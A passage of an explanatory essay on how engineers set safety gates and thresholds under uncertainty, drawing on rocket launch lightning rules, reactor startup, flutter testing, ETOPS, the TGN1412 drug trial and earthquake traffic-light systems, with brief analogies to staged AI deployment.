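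The measurements are a better reason to accept the shorter distance. Electric fields in the anvil clouds dropped below 3,000 volts per metre before the aircraft reached the cloud's edge, so 3 nautical miles of clear air still left a margin. The 2009 rules adopted the shorter distance for several situations. On 23 November 2009, in only the second launch under those rules, an Atlas rocket avoided a one-day postponement that would have cost $1.4 million.

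At first, staff had to estimate the radar reading by hand, using a method that overstated it, so errors tended to cause needless holds rather than unsafe launches. The Lightning Advisory Panel later replaced the calculation with a simpler measure, the strongest echo anywhere in the block. Under the current standard, that echo must be below 7.5 dBZ (the unit of radar reflectivity) before a rocket can fly through or close to an attached anvil. For comparison, the standard counts 18 dBZ as rain or other precipitation.

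The rule for thick cloud layers took longer to improve. It forbids flight through a layer at least 4,500 feet thick if any part of it is between 0°C and −20°C. McNamara and colleagues wrote that this rule always gave a warning when there was danger, but far more than 80% of its warnings were false alarms. The aircraft campaign was meant to study these clouds too, but a drought kept the crew from collecting the data. The rule did not change in 2009, but the 2023 standard exempts thick layers that return only a weak radar echo.

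### What scrubbed launches cost

In the late 1990s, weather delayed or scrubbed (cancelled for the day) one third of countdowns at Cape Canaveral and the neighbouring Kennedy Space Center, according to Roeder, Sardonia and colleagues in *Avoiding Triggered Lightning Threat to Space Launch from the Eastern Range*. By 2010, McNamara and colleagues thought the lightning rules might be the leading weather cause of delays and scrubs. Before a large revision in 1998, the scrub rate from the lightning rules alone was 4.7% in Florida and 5.4% at Vandenberg in California, even though that coast has few thunderstorms. The similar rates make sense if the danger comes mainly from charged clouds rather than natural lightning.

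A rule can be worth keeping even if it causes many false alarms. Suppose a scrub costs $1.4 million and one in 20 scrubs under a rule prevents the loss of a rocket. The rule saves money on average if the rocket and its payload are worth more than $28 million, which many are. If only one scrub in 1,000 prevents a loss, the break-even point rises to about $1.4 billion, and the rule is hard to defend on cost alone. In the first case, all officials need to know about severity is that the loss would exceed $28 million.

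They also need to know roughly how often the rule prevents an accident. Launch records can't show this, because nobody knows what would have happened to a rocket that stayed on the ground. The aircraft flights helped by measuring the danger without risking a launch. In any field, a gate's operators can find out whether its holds are unnecessary only if they can safely study the cases they turn away.

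### Limiting who can be hurt

The lightning rules also protect the system that destroys a rocket if it veers off course. Such systems are part of range safety, which is meant to protect people when rockets fail, as some will.

Section 450.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety criteria*, sets the main limits for American commercial launches. According to the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online version of the Code, the section limits expected casualties among the general public to 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. The chance of injuring any particular member of the public must not exceed one in a million. Operators must also set up aircraft hazard areas that keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting a plane to no more than one in a million.

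These are ordinary risk limits, so a rocket that rarely fails could pass even if a crash would be terrible. The regulation therefore adds protection against what it calls a high consequence event. According to FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), an operator can provide this protection by demonstrating that the rocket is reliable enough, being ready to abort the flight, or showing that the consequences of a failure would be small.

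To show the last of these, the operator calculates conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. This number must be no more than 0.001 in areas outside the operator's control, for any reasonably foreseeable failure in any significant period of flight.

Suppose a failure has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening and would cause 0.05 casualties on average. Its contribution to the overall risk is 0.00005, half the limit for the public, so the launch could pass the ordinary test. But the conditional figure is 0.05, 50 times the limit. If engineers make the failure 100 times less likely, its contribution to the overall risk falls by the same factor, but the conditional figure stays at 0.05. The operator would have to move the flight path away from people, use flight abort, or persuade the regulator that the rocket's demonstrated reliability is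 sufficient.

This test doesn't require knowing the probability of failure, but it still requires a model of the consequences. The FAA's official guide to the calculation, *AC 450.101-1B* (2024), covers failures such as an engine that doesn't ignite or doesn't shut off. For each failure, analysts have to work out where debris would fall and how many people would be there. The calculation omits any failure that nobody foresaw. The result is also an average, so 0.001 could mean a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring one person or a one-in-a-million chance of injuring 1,000.

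Flight abort depends less on foreseeing the cause of a failure. Before launch, the operator sets limits on where and how the rocket may fly, and the flight safety system must end the flight if live data show the rocket has crossed one. Because the system takes time to act, the limits must lie short of the point where debris could reach people. They must also allow for the failure of the safety system itself, and the operator must try to avoid aborts that would endanger the public more than letting the rocket continue.

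Here too, missing data can end a flight. If tracking data become invalid and the rocket might cross a limit, the system must abort without waiting for proof that it has gone off course. The operator must also set limits that stop a rocket with an important reading outside its expected range from entering a part of the flight where a failure would endanger many more people. Such a limit is a gate in the middle of the flight. For example, if a rocket were flying correctly over the sea with an abnormal engine reading, the system would end the flight before the rocket passed over a city.

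Physical containment is simpler. The operator shows that the rocket doesn't have enough energy for any hazard from its flight to reach beyond a defined area, and clears the public and critical assets from that area. Analysts don't need to list every way the rocket could fail, because its energy limits how far the harm can spread.

The methods therefore differ in how much engineers have to know before they can use them:

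| Method | What engineers must know | What they can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning criteria | What makes a strike possible and how to observe it | What a strike would damage |
| Conditional casualty test | Whom each foreseeable failure would hurt | How likely the failure is |
| Flight abort | Where the rocket is and where its debris could fall | Why it went off course |
| Physical containment | The farthest that harm could reach, and that nobody is there | Which failure will happen, and how likely it is |

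Other fields can choose between these methods in the same way. A laboratory studying an unfamiliar virus may not know how deadly it is, but if staff know how it spreads, they can seal the room and filter the air. AI companies try something similar when they restrict who can use a model and which systems it can reach. But to count as containment in the launch regulation's sense, these restrictions would need evidence that the model could not get past them, just as a rocket operator must show that the rocket can't leave the cleared area.

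## How do engineers advance in steps towards an unknown limit?

The lightning rules work because scientists know roughly where the danger begins, at an electric field of 3,000 volts per metre. When nobody knows where a limit lies, engineers can approach it in steps. They take a small step, measure how the system responds, extrapolate to estimate where the limit is, and use that estimate to choose the next step. Each step is a small gate that engineers can use without knowing how bad it would be to cross the limit, as long as some measurement changes before they reach it.

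### Starting a nuclear reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. If *k* is 1, the reactor is critical, meaning the reaction sustains itself. If *k* goes too far above 1, the power rises too fast to control.

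Operators can estimate the critical point before they reach it. They put a neutron source in the core while *k* is still below 1. Each source neutron leads to an average total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, called the multiplication, *M*. Because *M* grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, it is awkward to extrapolate, so operators extrapolate its inverse, 1/*M* = 1 − *k*, which falls to zero at the critical point.

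*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to Enrico Fermi, who used it while building CP-1, the first reactor. His team measured the neutrons as they added layers of uranium and plotted the inverse of the readings. The plot clearly showed in advance which layer would make the pile critical.

Suppose a detector counts 100 neutrons per second before operators add any fuel, 125 after 10 units and 167 after 20. Dividing 100 by each count gives an inverse multiplication of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. This value falls by 0.2 for every 10 units, so the predicted limit, where it reaches zero, is 50 units. If the operators may go at most halfway from their current level to the predicted limit, they can add 15 more units, for a total of 35.

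If the line stays straight, the count at 35 units will be 333. The table shows what happens if it is 500 instead:

| Fuel loaded | Neutron count | 1/*M* | Predicted critical point | Furthest next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | – | – |
| 10 | 125 | 0.8 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 167 | 0.6 | 50 | 35 |
| 35 | 500 | 0.2 | 42.5 | 38.75 |

The earlier prediction was too high by 7.5 units, but the halfway rule stopped the operators 7.5 units short of the new one.

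Early predictions can be much worse than that. *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which operators withdraw control rods, which absorb neutrons, instead of adding fuel. The count is 50 at the start and 55 after 2 inches. A line through those two points predicts that the reactor will become critical at 22 inches, but the full set of measurements puts the critical point at about 13. From 2 inches, a halfway rule would permit a move to 12, which is barely safe. A rule that allowed 60% of the distance would permit a move to 14, which is past the limit. By 4 inches the prediction has dropped to about 13, so one more small step is enough to correct the error.

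Operators can trust the signal mainly because 1/*M* is zero at the critical point by definition, even though the line may bend on the way there. Predictions also improve as operators get closer. Hutchinson and colleagues reworked wartime measurements on uranium spheres and found that the small spheres gave widely varying estimates of the critical mass, while the larger ones gave estimates closer to the modern figure of 46.36 kg. However, the counts follow *M* only if the neutron source and the detector's position and efficiency stay the same.

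The method can also be more accurate than a computer model. *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass* (Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues, 2014) describes five training runs in which staff stacked thin uranium foils between plastic plates. Before the last addition, they used the two latest data points to predict how many foils would make the stack critical. The final stacks were all at or just above the critical point, and none exceeded the prediction by more than 0.4 of a foil. A simulation put the critical point about 1.5 foils too low, probably because it lacked data on how neutrons scatter in the plastic.

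Going slightly past critical was safe because about 0.8% of the neutrons in these stacks appeared late, some many seconds after the fission that led to them. If the excess above critical is smaller than that share, the reaction can't keep growing without the late neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough for people to act. The largest excess in the five runs was 40% of that share.

Operators also have to wait before they trust a reading. According to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, the neutron population typically takes one or two minutes to settle after a step, and longer as the reactor approaches critical. Someone who reads the count too early will get a low number and think the limit is further away than it is, so operators have to advance more slowly as they get closer to it.

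Finally, the operators need a way to stop the reaction. Guidance for a training reactor at TU Dresden requires that the control rods can always bring *k* back below 1. *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, the instructions for an early research reactor, requires staff to start with a raised safety rod that they could drop back into the core. Commercial plants also divide the work into larger stages. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* covers fuel loading, first criticality, low-power tests and the rise to full power. Under an NRC procedure (NRC, 1984), inspectors check daily that staff are keeping up their inverse multiplication plots.

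### Flutter in aircraft

Aircraft engineers track a less reliable signal called damping, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away. At zero damping the vibration continues indefinitely, and below zero it grows. When a gust shakes a wing, the vibration normally dies away, but above a certain speed the airflow can make it grow. This is called flutter, and it often breaks the structure.

Early pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it was stable. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) dates the first formal test to 1935, when Von Schlippe in Germany shook an aircraft with a rotating unbalanced weight at higher and higher speeds. He plotted the size of the vibration, which grows rapidly near the flutter speed. Several German aircraft went through this kind of test safely, but in 1938 a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed, probably partly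 because the shaking and recording equipment was poor.

In a modern flutter test, the pilot holds a series of steady speeds while engineers shake the aircraft, measure the damping and extrapolate to the next speed. The F-14 fighter needed 489 of these measurements. American rules for large airliners also require designers to show that the aircraft is free from flutter up to 15% beyond its design dive speed, although designers cover the last part by analysis rather than in flight.

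This works well if damping falls gradually. During tests of a KC-135 tanker with upturned wingtips, two vibrations began to reinforce each other as speed rose, and damping dropped steadily until engineers stopped the test. An F-16 carrying a particular set of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks allowed a more direct check, because its vibrations stayed small enough for the pilot to fly safely to zero damping. A straight line through the earlier readings had predicted that point closely.

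But Kehoe warns that a few extra knots can be enough to make a stable aircraft unstable. Suppose the damping of one vibration is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 320 and 4% at 340. The trend reaches zero at 420 knots, so a halfway rule would permit 380. If a different part of the aircraft begins to flutter at 370, the pilot will reach that speed before 380, with no sign of the danger in the three readings. Kehoe considers the acceleration between test speeds the most critical part of the test, because engineers are then watching the raw signals without calculating the damping.

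Engineers can also miss flutter if they don't shake the aircraft hard enough. In one test in the 1950s, pulses from the rudder produced no flutter, but small rockets later set it off in a tail fin at a speed 5 knots lower. The aircraft had already flown beyond its flutter speed without anyone noticing. In 1986 a Transavia PL12 passed its flutter test and then shook violently on a later flight in rough weather. Weak shaking can also cause the opposite error, a false alarm, by making the measured damping too low.

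Researchers have tried to improve the predictions. NASA Tech Briefs describes a small test wing that engineers mounted on an F-15B to study flutter without risking a full-sized wing. For the fastest test points, NASA Tech Briefs' *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (2003) recommends relying heavily on methods that use flight data. This agrees with the experience of the reactor trainers, but it doesn't solve the problem of a vibration that gives no warning until the last few knots.

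### Earning longer flights over water

Some dangers give no useful signal during the step itself. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over an ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining engine, and an hour of normal running doesn't show that this engine will last three. Aviation regulators therefore let aircraft fly further from airports as evidence of engine reliability builds up across the fleet. The rules for these flights are called ETOPS, now short for extended operations.

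The basic American limit for twin-engine airliners is 60 minutes' flying time on one engine from a suitable airport. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency extended this to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988, and 207 for some North Pacific flights in 2000. An airline normally needed a year's experience with the same aircraft and engine before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could move to 180.

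The aircraft and engine need their own approval. Under FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the usual route requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service around the world and a sufficiently low rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over 12 months. The permitted rate falls as the distance grows:

| Longest diversion | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the other engine fails on the way |
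|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The last column multiplies the permitted rate by the length of the diversion. The stricter limits on longer diversions more than offset the extra flying time. But the calculation holds only if the two engines fail independently, and they would not if a mechanic made the same mistake on both. ETOPS maintenance programmes therefore include special procedures for work on both engines.

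The 250,000-hour service requirement can reliably exclude an engine that is much too unreliable, but not one that is only slightly too unreliable. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine would have five shutdowns on average over that period. If the true rate were 0.05, the chance of recording five or fewer would be only about 1.5%, but at 0.03 it would be about 24%.

Regulators keep measuring after they grant approval, which helps with the remaining cases. If the fleet's shutdown rate rises above its target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can withdraw the approval. Training material from ARSA (2024), a trade body for aircraft repairers, reproduces the limits that apply after approval, including a shutdown rate of 0.02 for the North Pacific flights of up to 207 minutes.

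A good engine record is not evidence about the risk of a fire in the hold, so the fire suppression system must last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. A manufacturer can also win approval without a service record, through a route the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777. It must run extensive ground and flight tests, track every fault, and show that it has removed the relevant problems found in its earlier aircraft. This route is reasonable for a new version of a familiar machine, but it depends on the old faults being a good guide to the new ones.

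Extended flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The maintenance that ETOPS rules required for these flights may have contributed to the decline.

### The TGN1412 trial

Drug developers usually test a drug in animals first and use the results to help choose a starting dose for people. This approach failed on 13 March 2006, when doctors at a research unit in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that binds to a receptor called CD28 on T cells, a type of immune cell. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that T cells normally need two separate signals to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them without the usual signal from an antigen, the foreign material that T cells recognise. Researchers expected from studies in mice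 that it would mainly increase the number of regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system.

*TGN1412*, a history of the drug of that name, reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight each week for four weeks. The volunteers received 0.1 mg per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six men developed a cytokine storm, a flood of the chemical signals that cause inflammation, and were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. All survived, but some had permanent injuries.

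Investigators soon ruled out contamination. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that the human and monkey CD28 receptors match, which counted against the theory that the drug bound less strongly to the monkeys' version. Around 2010 researchers found a more convincing explanation in effector memory T cells, which stay in the tissues after an infection and release inflammatory signals if it returns. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys, a difference that nobody knew about in 2006, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*.

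This may not be the whole explanation. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, suggests that researchers underestimated the role of a second group of receptors, which bind to the antibody's stem. But if the main explanation is right, the developers' careful tests in monkeys would not have revealed the danger even at a higher dose, because in monkeys the cells that caused it had no target for the drug.

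The starting dose was also less cautious than it looked. It was 500 times lower than the dose given to monkeys, but later calculations suggested that it was enough to occupy about 90% of the volunteers' CD28 receptors and so produce most of the drug's effect at the first step.

The timing made the accident worse because symptoms began roughly an hour after each infusion, and staff had treated most of the volunteers before the first man showed any. If staff had waited a day after treating him, they would have had good reason not to treat the other five.

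An expert group under Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations considerably influenced later trials. Under European guidance from 2007, developers of high-risk drugs also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, using evidence such as tests on human cells. If this gives a lower starting dose than the animal studies, they use the lower one. For example, if animal studies suggest starting at 0.1 mg per kilogram but tests on human cells suggest that effects begin at 0.001 mg per kilogram, the trial should start no higher than 0.001, and lower if the developers add a safety margin.

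The guidance also calls for staggered dosing, in which staff give one person the drug and watch for a reaction before treating the next. Regulators strengthened the guidance in 2017, after a volunteer died in another early-stage trial, in Rennes, France. A lower starting dose reduces the chance of serious harm, while staggering limits how many people are harmed, which is useful even when nobody can predict how severe the reaction might be.

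### When advancing in steps works

Engineers need a smooth signal, small steps, time to react and a way to back out. The signal must respond to the danger itself and begin to change well before the limit. The physics ensures that inverse multiplication does this, but damping does it for only some kinds of flutter. Engineers can also write down a prediction before each step and stop if the result differs by more than the expected error. This can expose a bad extrapolation, but it would not have helped with the monkey tests, whose results gave the developers no reason for doubt.

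Whether a step is small depends on its effect, which can't be judged from the size of the change alone. One five-hundredth of a safe dose may still have a large effect, and moving a rod 2 inches may bring a system much closer to the limit than the 2 inches before. The first step is the hardest to choose because there are no earlier results to extrapolate from. One way to compensate is to expose fewer people to it, for example by treating one volunteer or releasing an AI model to a few users.

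Time to react depends on the interval between steps as well as on the speed of the danger. If a warning takes 60 minutes to appear and staff take a step every 10 minutes, they will take about six more steps before they see the result of the first. Between steps, they need to wait at least as long as the slowest warning they rely on takes to appear, which is difficult if nobody knows how long that is.

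Engineers also need a way to retreat that works faster than the harm develops. Reactor operators can drop a control rod, and a pilot who notices flutter early enough can slow down. The FAA can withdraw an approval, but that doesn't help an aircraft already over the ocean, so each flight needs its own fuel plan and a suitable airport within range. Doctors can stop an infusion, but they can't easily remove a drug the patient has already received.

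## What if the warning signs come too late?

Some dangers keep growing after people stop causing them. When companies pump fluid deep underground, the pressure can make old faults slip, and the largest earthquake sometimes comes after pumping stops. Nobody can predict how large it will be, so operators watch the small earthquakes and stop pumping when one exceeds a set magnitude. This is probably the closest engineering parallel to a deployment gate for an AI system whose worst failure nobody can forecast.

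Companies inject fluid underground for several reasons. Hydraulic fracturing uses it to crack shale and release gas. Oil and gas producers pump wastewater into deep rock to dispose of it. Enhanced geothermal projects inject fluid to open cracks in hot rock, so that water can flow through and carry heat to the surface.

### Green, amber and red

The earthquake engineer Julian Bommer and his colleagues developed the first traffic-light system for this purpose, at a geothermal project in Berlín, El Salvador. *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?* (Verdon and Bommer, 2020) describes the usual form, in which the operator continues as normal on green, proceeds with caution on amber (for example, by pumping more slowly), and stops on red.

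The red level varies widely. It was magnitude 0.5 in the UK and is 1.0 in Ohio, 2.7 in California and 4.0 around Fox Creek in Alberta. Alberta's regulator sets it lower where an earthquake could do more damage, at 3.0 near the town of Red Deer and 2.5 near the Brazeau Dam.

Verdon and Bommer prefer a limit on magnitude to a limit on shaking, even though damage depends on how hard the ground shakes at each building. They prefer magnitude because staff can calculate it quickly even if one instrument fails, whereas a sparse network can miss the strongest shaking. A brief peak in shaking can also be harmless. At Berlín, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck after pumping had stopped and pushed the shaking past the red level, but nobody reported any damage.

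The system depends on earthquakes growing gradually, so that small ones give a warning, and on the danger fading once pumping stops. If a large earthquake came with no smaller ones before it, staff would have no warning to act on. Staff could also follow the rule perfectly and still not prevent a "trailing event", a large earthquake that comes after pumping has stopped.

### How far below the limit to stop

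The Gutenberg-Richter law describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

*N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more, *a* reflects how active the area is, and *b* is usually close to 1. When *b* is 1, earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more are a tenth as common as those of magnitude 2 or more.

Suppose the red level is magnitude 2.0, and the operator expects one more earthquake of at least that size after stopping. With *b* = 1, the expected number of earthquakes is 0.1 at magnitude 3.0 or above and 0.01 at 4.0 or above. If the earthquakes occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, at 3.0 or above and about 1% at 4.0 or above.

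If a nearby town can tolerate anything below magnitude 4.0, and its officials accept a 1% chance of an earthquake of 4.0 or more, a red level of 2.0 is low enough. At a red level of 3.9, with one more earthquake expected above it, the chance of reaching 4.0 after the stop would be about 55%.

More generally, let *n* be the number of earthquakes at or above the red level that the operator expects after stopping, and *p* the accepted chance of reaching the intolerable magnitude. For small *p*, the red level must be about log₁₀(*n*/*p*)/*b* below that magnitude:

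| Earthquakes expected after the stop | Accepted chance | Gap if *b* = 1 | Gap if *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The operator can estimate *n* while pumping. *Autonomous decision-making against induced seismicity in deep fluid injections* (2018) models the earthquake rate as proportional to the flow of fluid during injection and decaying exponentially after the pumps stop. The expected number still to come is the rate when the pumps stop multiplied by the time constant of the decay. If the well is producing one red-level earthquake every two days and the time constant is four days, the operator should expect two more after stopping. Halving the flow before stopping would halve that number, which is a good reason to have an amber level.

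This calculation doesn't need a maximum magnitude, but it doesn't limit the damage in the unlucky 1% of cases. An earthquake one magnitude unit larger releases about 32 times as much energy but is only ten times rarer, so the distribution of energy per earthquake is heavy-tailed.

### Basel, Pohang and Preston New Road

Three projects show different ways in which a traffic light can fail:

| Site | Largest before the final stop | Largest afterwards | Delay after the final stop |
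|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2006 | 2.6 | 3.4 | Hours |
| Pohang, 2017 | 3.2 | 5.5 | About two months |
| Preston New Road, 2019 | 1.6 | 2.9 | Three days |

The geothermal project at Basel, in Switzerland, had a four-level warning system (green, yellow, orange and red) with limits on earthquake magnitude and ground shaking. Injection began on the evening of 2 December 2006 and stopped at 11:33 on 8 December, according to *Static behaviour of induced seismicity* (2015). A magnitude 2.6 earthquake had exceeded the limit for continuing. A larger earthquake, of magnitude 3.4, struck later that day and caused slight damage, such as cracked plaster. The operator suspended the project, and three years of risk analysis followed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pohang City Proposes Establishment of Research Institute*.

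Staff at Basel did stop, so the main fault was the threshold. *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016) notes that experts had mostly set such thresholds by judgement, and that the early earthquakes at Basel already suggested that people would feel later ones. The magnitude 3.4 earthquake that followed also had a substantial chance of happening. If the operator expected one more earthquake of at least magnitude 2.6 and *b* was 1, the chance of one of at least 3.4 was about 15%.

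Pohang was South Korea's first enhanced geothermal project, with two wells about 4 km deep on the edge of a city of 500,000 people. In April 2017 a magnitude 3.2 earthquake exceeded the project's red level of 2.0, but the operator injected more water in August and September. The magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck on 15 November. Victoria University of Wellington's *Energy lessons from South Korea* reports that it injured 135 people and caused more than $75 million in direct damage, and Stanford News (2019) reports that it forced more than 1,700 people into emergency housing. The government closed the plant permanently. Residents sued, and Asia Business Daily's *Experts from Academia and Legal Circles Gather* (2025) describes a forum where experts were still debating an appeal court's ruling.

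*Triggering of the Pohang, Korea, Earthquake (Mw 5.5)* (Ellsworth, Giardini and colleagues, 2019) reports that a panel of investigators concluded that injection into one of the wells had activated an unmapped fault. The project had passed its red level, which was 3.5 magnitude units below the damaging earthquake, seven months before that earthquake. If the panel is right, the worse failure was to resume injection after such a clear warning.

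The operator had taken other precautions. McGarr and Majer (2023), in *The 2017 Pohang, South Korea, Mw 5.4 main shock*, point out that injection averaged only about 10 cubic metres a day over 600 days, compared with around 2,000 at many similar projects. Staff also let water flow back out after each injection. McGarr and Majer think the earthquake may have been natural, since one of the same size had struck 40 km away in 2016. If it was natural, no traffic light could have prevented it, but most published studies attribute it to the injection.

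At Preston New Road, a shale gas site in north-west England, the red-light level of magnitude 0.5 was the strictest for any hydraulic fracturing. But after a red light, the operator had to pause for only 18 hours and could then inject again once the earthquakes had fallen below 0.5. A magnitude 1.6 earthquake struck on 21 August 2019, and the operator resumed on 23 August. On 26 August, people in Blackpool and Preston felt a magnitude 2.9 earthquake. The government then stopped all hydraulic fracturing for shale gas in England.

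Here the rule itself allowed work to resume too soon. Verdon and Bommer infer from Preston New Road and Pohang that a fault can stay easy to disturb long after fluid first makes it slip, and that magnitudes then continue from the level they reached before. A lower red level might have helped at Basel, but at the other two sites it would probably have made little difference unless it had also kept the pumps off for longer.

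A hold therefore needs a good condition for ending as well as for starting. An 18-hour wait is not in itself evidence that the fault is safer, and a quiet period may just reflect the lack of pumping. Letting the fluid flow back out might reduce the stress, but Verdon and Bommer knew of no study that had shown this in practice.

### How often warnings fall short

Verdon and Bommer reviewed 35 cases of earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing to find out how common such surprises are. In 60% of them, no earthquake exceeded the previous largest by as much as one magnitude unit. In four cases, the largest jump was more than two units, with a confirmed maximum of 2.7. Two other cases had no recorded warning.

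Some of those surprises may come from poor instruments. The first analysis of a 2018 sequence near Septimus, in British Columbia, found no small earthquakes before the largest one, but later analyses found them in the recordings. Estimates of the largest earthquake's magnitude ranged from 3.9 to 4.2. An error of that size could easily put an earthquake on the wrong side of a red level.

In about a quarter of the 35 cases, the largest earthquake came after pumping stopped. These earthquakes were at most 1.6 magnitude units larger than the largest one during pumping. Most came within four days of the stop, and the longest delay was 23 days. No case had both a large jump during pumping and a large increase afterwards.

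Verdon and Bommer recommend setting the red level 2 to 2.5 units below the magnitude to avoid. About 15% of their cases had a jump or trailing increase of more than two units, or no warning, so even this gap can fail. But the sample probably exaggerates the danger, because researchers mostly write about wells that cause trouble.

The waiting times are harder to apply elsewhere. All 35 cases involved shale gas wells, where pumping usually lasts days or weeks, and the two-month delay at Pohang was longer than the delay in any of them. Earthquakes can also continue after fluid extraction stops. After gas production ended at Groningen in the Netherlands, an earthquake at Zeerijp reached magnitude 3.4, almost as large as the field's record of 3.6.

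Theory gives a similar gap. Verdon and Bommer describe an estimate by the seismologist Ryan Schultz and colleagues, who assumed that 20% of earthquakes come after pumping stops. With *b* = 1, Schultz's team estimated a 90% chance that magnitudes would then rise by less than one unit, a 99% chance of less than two, and a 99.9% chance of less than three. Verdon and Bommer ran their own simulation without assuming that a red-level earthquake had already occurred, and found only a 2% chance of a rise of more than one unit. Schultz's more cautious figures seem better for setting a red level, since the operator will rely on it only after an earthquake has crossed it.

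Schultz and colleagues also proposed choosing red levels according to the people and buildings nearby. They would stop operations when shaking becomes a nuisance, which leaves a margin before it does damage, and set the amber level two magnitude units lower. *Risk-Informed Recommendations for Managing Hydraulic Fracturing Induced Seismicity via Traffic Light Protocols* (2020) converts shaking into a magnitude by combining population density with forecasts of the largest earthquake and of how the local ground amplifies shaking. *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* adds the risk that a collapsing building kills a particular person.

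For the Eagle Ford shale in Texas, this approach gives red levels from magnitude 2.0 to 5.0, with lower levels where shaking would affect more people. That is fairer than a single limit for the whole region, because the same earthquake does far more harm under a town than under empty land. But the result depends most on the forecast of the maximum magnitude, and seismologists disagree about whether they can forecast it.

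### Does the injected volume limit the largest earthquake?

Operators know how much fluid they pump, so a formula that used this volume to calculate the largest possible earthquake would be very useful. *Maximum magnitude earthquakes induced by fluid injection* (McGarr, 2014) proposes one based on seismic moment, which measures an earthquake's size by combining the area of the slip, its distance and the rock's rigidity. In this formula, the largest possible moment is the volume of fluid multiplied by the rock's rigidity.

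At Basel the operator injected about 12,000 cubic metres of fluid. With a typical rigidity of 30 billion pascals, the formula gives a maximum moment of 3.6 × 10¹⁴ newton-metres, or magnitude 3.7. The largest earthquake there had a magnitude of 3.4, which was within the limit, and the largest earthquakes at the other sites McGarr examined were also within their limits. But the formula assumes that earthquakes stay in the rock that the fluid has weakened, and McGarr warned against treating it as an absolute physical limit.

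Van der Elst, Page and colleagues (2016), in *Induced earthquake magnitudes are as large as (statistically) expected*, explained the same records differently. In their view, injecting more fluid causes more earthquakes, and each one is another draw from the Gutenberg-Richter distribution, whose upper limit is the same as for natural earthquakes in the area. If *b* is 1 and injection causes 1,000 earthquakes of at least magnitude 1, the most likely maximum is magnitude 4, and with 10,000 earthquakes it is magnitude 5.

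Van der Elst and colleagues tested this on the sites in McGarr's collection. The largest earthquakes were about the size predicted from the number of earlier ones, and the number of earthquakes grew in proportion to the volume of fluid injected. If volume set the maximum size, the largest earthquakes should tend to come late, when operators have injected the most. In 13 of 22 sequences the largest came in the second half, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers left out sites where operators had stopped injecting because of a large earthquake.

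Verdon and Bommer found a stronger pattern in hydraulic fracturing, where the largest earthquake came in the later part of 17 out of 24 sequences. They take this as evidence that magnitudes grow as injection continues, which would make warnings more reliable. Their result may have the same bias, though, since a large earthquake can end the pumping and so cut the sequence short.

These data can't settle the dispute, because both theories predict larger earthquakes as the volume grows. Van der Elst and colleagues calculate that the predictions can be told apart only at around magnitude 6, or about 30 million cubic metres injected into one connected body of rock. They regard the volume limit as an untested hypothesis until there are enough injections on that scale.

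The Pohang earthquake seemed to contradict the formula. Injecting about 6,000 cubic metres of water should have limited the earthquake to roughly magnitude 3.5, and McGarr and Majer acknowledge that its moment exceeded the limit by a factor of several hundred. They reply that the formula covers only "induced" earthquakes, which stay within the rock affected by injection. A "triggered" earthquake starts in that rock but continues along a larger fault, releasing natural strain.

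This defends the formula but makes it much less useful for a gate. To rely on the limit, an operator would have to know in advance that no earthquake will spread onto a larger fault, and at Pohang nobody had mapped the fault. McGarr and Majer quote Ellsworth and colleagues as saying that the volume limit was part of the rationale for Pohang's thresholds.

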